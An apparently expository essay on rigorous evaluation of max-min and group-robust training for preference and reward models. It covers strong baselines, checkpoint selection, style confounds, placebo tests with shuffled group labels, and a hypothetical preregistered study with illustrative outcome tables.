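A gain for the worst-off group may also be a gain for everybody. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) splits a model's prediction of an annotator's rating into two parts, the crowd's average rating of the text and a shift for the annotator's demographics. Giving the model the demographics made its estimate of the crowd's average more accurate, although that average doesn't depend on who the annotator is. Someone who looked only at one group's score could have mistaken this improvement for a better estimate of how that group differs from the crowd.

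Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a general gain of this kind with real users in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model tuned to their own past ratings to a generic model, but a model tuned on all participants' ratings together did almost as well. If the generic model had been the only baseline, the benefit of training on PRISM data would have been mistaken for a benefit of personalisation. Both tuned models also wrote longer and more sycophantic answers, so some of their advantage may come from style.

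Whether to subtract the effect of style is a difficult question. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for how much annotator $k$ favours some attribute, such as length:

$$P_k(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\theta_k(\delta_1-\delta_2)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. If we add 1 to the reward of every long response and subtract 1 from every $\theta_k$, no probability changes. We can therefore tell from the votes that one annotator likes long answers more than another, but not whether their shared preference for long answers is a bias or a sign that long answers are better. The same applies to groups, so researchers should report the gain both with and without an adjustment for length.

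Adjusting for one attribute may not be enough. Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators with two biases and found that correcting for one removed only part of it and left the other in the model.

### What happened in image and text classification

Researchers studying worst-group accuracy in classifiers have learned how much the baseline matters. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with inverse-size weighting, choosing each method's stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a wider search in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method on each dataset, they tried 50 random settings of the learning rate, batch size and penalty on large parameters. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs,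 words such as "never" are a misleading cue that the two sentences contradict each other.

| | Waterbirds | Celebrities | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa: ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Sagawa: inverse-size weights | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Sagawa: group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi: ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Idrissi: inverse-size weights | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
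| Idrissi: group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

In the first study, group DRO beats ordinary training by 27.7 points on the bird photographs and 41.1 on the celebrity photographs. In the second, the gains shrink to 1.6 and 7.2 points, mostly because ordinary training does much better than in the first. Inverse-size weighting comes close to group DRO on both image datasets in both studies.

The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO beats every simpler method by at least 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words affect only a small part of this dataset, so full balancing is too drastic. On a fourth dataset, of online comments, inverse-size weighting scored 72.0% and group DRO 69.9%. The two methods tie at 81.3% when averaged over the three datasets other than MultiNLI.

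A baseline can also do badly because its settings were chosen to suit the new method, so each method needs its own tuning. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs at 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO. But ordinary training reached 60.0% with the default penalty, so most of the 63-point gain comes from the strong penalty hurting the baseline.

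The way checkpoints are chosen can affect results more than the training objective does. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, group DRO averaged 80.5% over their four datasets and ordinary training averaged 73.5%. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered ordinary training's score by 15.6 points and group DRO's by 14.9. A paper that chose its own method by worst-group accuracy and the baseline by average accuracy would therefore report a gain of 22.6 points instead of 7.0. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) avoids this by using group labels to choose the final version of every method, including those that ignore the labels in training.

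When there are many groups, the lowest group's validation score is a noisy basis for choosing settings. In tests for *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), choosing settings by the average score of the three lowest groups led to higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the lowest score alone.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues later found, in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), that balancing can fail too. They balanced the classes in the data (such as blond and not blond) instead of the groups, and trained for longer than usual. On the celebrity photographs and the online comments, giving the smaller class extra weight raised the worst group's accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to about the level without balancing. They believe the model had memorised the few examples it was trained on most often. Stopping early seems to prevent the collapse, so a researcher who trains the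 weighted baseline for too long makes a max-min method look better than it is.

Discarding data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size is more stable than weighting. It averaged 78.8% in the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, compared with 78.4% for weighting, and *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it can help a linear classifier when extreme values are common in the data. But discarding data can hurt if it balances the wrong groups. When LaBonte and colleagues discarded photographs of landbirds to match the number of waterbirds, they lost most of the few that showed landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

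*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, covering 20 methods with 16 settings each on 12 datasets. Without group labels, the methods consistently beat ordinary training where the data contained misleading cues or classes of very unequal size. They helped little where some kinds of example were simply rare. Of these cases, that is the closest to a preference dataset with few people from one group.

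### When groups disagree about the answer

Methods that apply group DRO to preference pairs, such as *TPO* (2026), also need strong baselines, but the finding that simple balancing is usually enough may not hold for them.

With the bird photographs, balancing only has to stop the model from relying on the background, but when groups want different answers from a shared model, the weights determine whose preference wins. Suppose three groups of equal size compare responses A and B, and two always prefer A while the third always prefers B. Inverse-size weighting changes nothing because the groups are already equal, and a reward model learns that A wins two thirds of the time. Tuning can then make the model answer A almost every time, as in the earlier example with 80 and 20 annotators. A max-min objective would make it give A and B equally often.

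Fixed weights of 25%, 25% and 50% would have the same effect. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses some set of fixed weights always leads to the max-min solution, although finding the weights can require solving the max-min problem first. Another control is therefore to train an ordinary model with the average weights from a max-min run. If this model does as well as the max-min model, the method's contribution was finding good weights, and changing them during training was unnecessary.

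The need for strong regularisation probably depends on whether members of opposed groups judge the same pairs. If they do, a shared model can't satisfy both groups, so there is always some training error for a max-min objective to reduce. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so few pairs repeat. A large model trained for long enough could then memorise nearly every judgement, and the ordinary and max-min objectives would produce almost the same solution, as happened with the celebrity photographs.

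### A placebo test

A placebo test checks whether a method uses real differences between groups, which none of these baselines shows. It randomly assigns the annotators to groups of the same sizes as the real ones and reruns the whole method. Each person's judgements stay together, so the reassignment removes only the link between people and groups.

Suppose group D supplies 8% of the annotators. After the shuffle, about 8% of the people in each random group come from D, so D's judgements carry about 8% of the total weight no matter how the method weights the random groups. With the real labels, weighting four groups equally would give D's judgements 25%. If the lowest score rises as much with random groups as with real ones, the rise must come from something in the procedure other than the grouping, such as a different learning rate.

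Researchers should score the placebo model on the real groups, because the random groups all contain the same mix of people. Their true scores are therefore nearly equal, and the lowest of them isn't comparable with the lowest score among the real groups. If the model is group-conditioned, researchers also need to give the placebo model a random group label for each test participant.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran a placebo test on a model that predicts whether each of 5,002 people will call a comment toxic. The basic model has a separate final layer for each person. They added a layer for each demographic group, then shuffled people between the groups. For women, the score (macro F1, which counts both labels equally) was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant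 for any group. The model had already been trained on each person's earlier judgements, so group labels could still help it predict the judgements of people it has never seen.

Shuffling histories between users can exaggerate the effect of personalisation, because it can change the topic as well as the user. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied a model that assigns news articles to categories with the help of articles from the same user's history. Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the random user had usually written about other topics. Swapping in a similar user's history lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, and the model with the user's own history was 2.3 points better than one trained without any history. For users who were not in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar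 user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

Placebo groups have the same weakness when people write their own prompts. If D's members often ask about immigration, a method can use the real labels, but not the shuffled ones, to give more weight to immigration. The method could then beat the placebo without learning anything about what D's members prefer. Giving everyone the same prompts avoids this problem, as does shuffling labels only among people who ask about similar topics.

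A single shuffle could score unusually high or low by chance. For a reward model, researchers can score as many versions as they like on the same held-out judgements, so repeating the shuffle takes only computing time. If the unshuffled version beats every shuffled one, the result is significant at the 5% level only if there were at least 19 shuffles.

### A complete study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a max-min method improves a single shared model for its worst-off group. The groups are residents of four countries, A to D. D scored lowest in a pilot with different participants, so the developer registers D in advance as the group the method should help. The developer sets 5 points as the smallest gain of interest and states that no other group should lose more than 5 points.

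| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People for training | 600 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| People for validation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| People for testing | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Nobody belongs to more than one row. Each person in the first two rows judges 25 preference pairs drawn from a shared set of prompts, which gives 25,000 training pairs, 2,000 of them from D. This is close to the amount available in PRISM. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on part of 26,876 PRISM pairs correctly predicted 64% of new participants' choices, about 3 points more than a 0.5-billion-parameter model. A 5-point gain in preference accuracy from a new objective would therefore be surprisingly large. This study's main score is the win rate rather than preference accuracy, because the win rate measures the answers that people would receive.

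The developer trains four kinds of model from the same starting model:

- Ordinary: standard training on all the pairs.
- Balanced: either inverse-size weights or equal-sized groups, whichever does better in validation.
- Placebo: the max-min method with people shuffled between groups.
- Max-min: the same method with the real groups.

The developer tries 20 settings for each kind of model, with the same number of training steps, and picks the setting and checkpoint with the highest validation score for the lowest-scoring group. The developer uses the real groups to make this choice for the placebo too, so the placebo differs from the max-min model only in the group labels used during training. The developer then trains five copies of each model with different random seeds, reshuffling the labels for each placebo copy.

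For the test, other residents of the four countries write 75 prompts per country. Each test participant sees 20 of the 300 prompts and ranks five unlabelled responses to each, shown in random order. One response comes from the starting model, and the others come from one copy of each kind of model. A model's score with a group is the share of that group's rankings that place its response above the starting model's.

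Responses are at most 100 words, so a participant reads about 10,000 words, which takes roughly an hour. Participants in PRISM-X earned £12 an hour. At that rate, paying the 600 people would cost £7,200.

Each group supplies 3,000 rankings. If two rankings by one person, or two rankings of one prompt, have a correlation of 0.05 in the difference between models, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{3000}{1+19\times0.05+9\times0.05}=1250$$

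because each person ranks responses to 20 prompts and 10 people from each group see each prompt. Assume also that in 30% of rankings exactly one of the two models being compared beats the starting model, and that copies of a model differ by about 1 point. The standard error of a difference is then 1.7 points, the 95% interval extends 3.3 points either way, and the power to detect a 5-point gain is about 85%.

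The developer will credit the max-min objective for the gain only if D's score is significantly higher with it than with each of the three controls. The next table shows win rates in percent for two possible outcomes. The first two columns of results are the same in both.

| | Ordinary | Max-min | Outcome 1: balanced | Outcome 1: placebo | Outcome 2: balanced | Outcome 2: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
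| A | 68 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| B | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| C | 61 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| D | **54** | **63** | **57** | **55** | **59** | **62** |
| Average, weighted by training shares | 65.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.3 |

In outcome 1, D's score with max-min training is 6 points higher than with balancing (interval 2.7 to 9.3) and 8 points higher than with the placebo (4.7 to 11.3). Using the real groups mattered, and the max-min objective raised D's score more than simple balancing did. But the advantage over balancing could be smaller than the 5 points the developer cares about. A also scores 3 points lower than with ordinary training (interval from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 0.3), so the loss could be larger than the developer said was acceptable.

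In outcome 2, D gains the same 9 points over ordinary training, but only 1 point over the placebo (−2.3 to 4.3). The interval excludes a contribution of 5 points from the real group labels. The model still serves D better than before, so the developer may want to keep it, but the gain must come from something that the max-min and placebo runs share. Response length would be a good first thing to check, because a small change in style could please D and annoy A.

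A third possibility is that the placebo scores 55 with D and the balanced model 62. The group labels would then have been useful, but the simpler method of weighting or discarding data would have achieved nearly the same result.

The published table should include the interval for every difference, each model's average response length, and each model's accuracy on factual questions when users push back. A paper that printed only the "Ordinary" and "Max-min" columns would report the same 9-point gain in all three cases.
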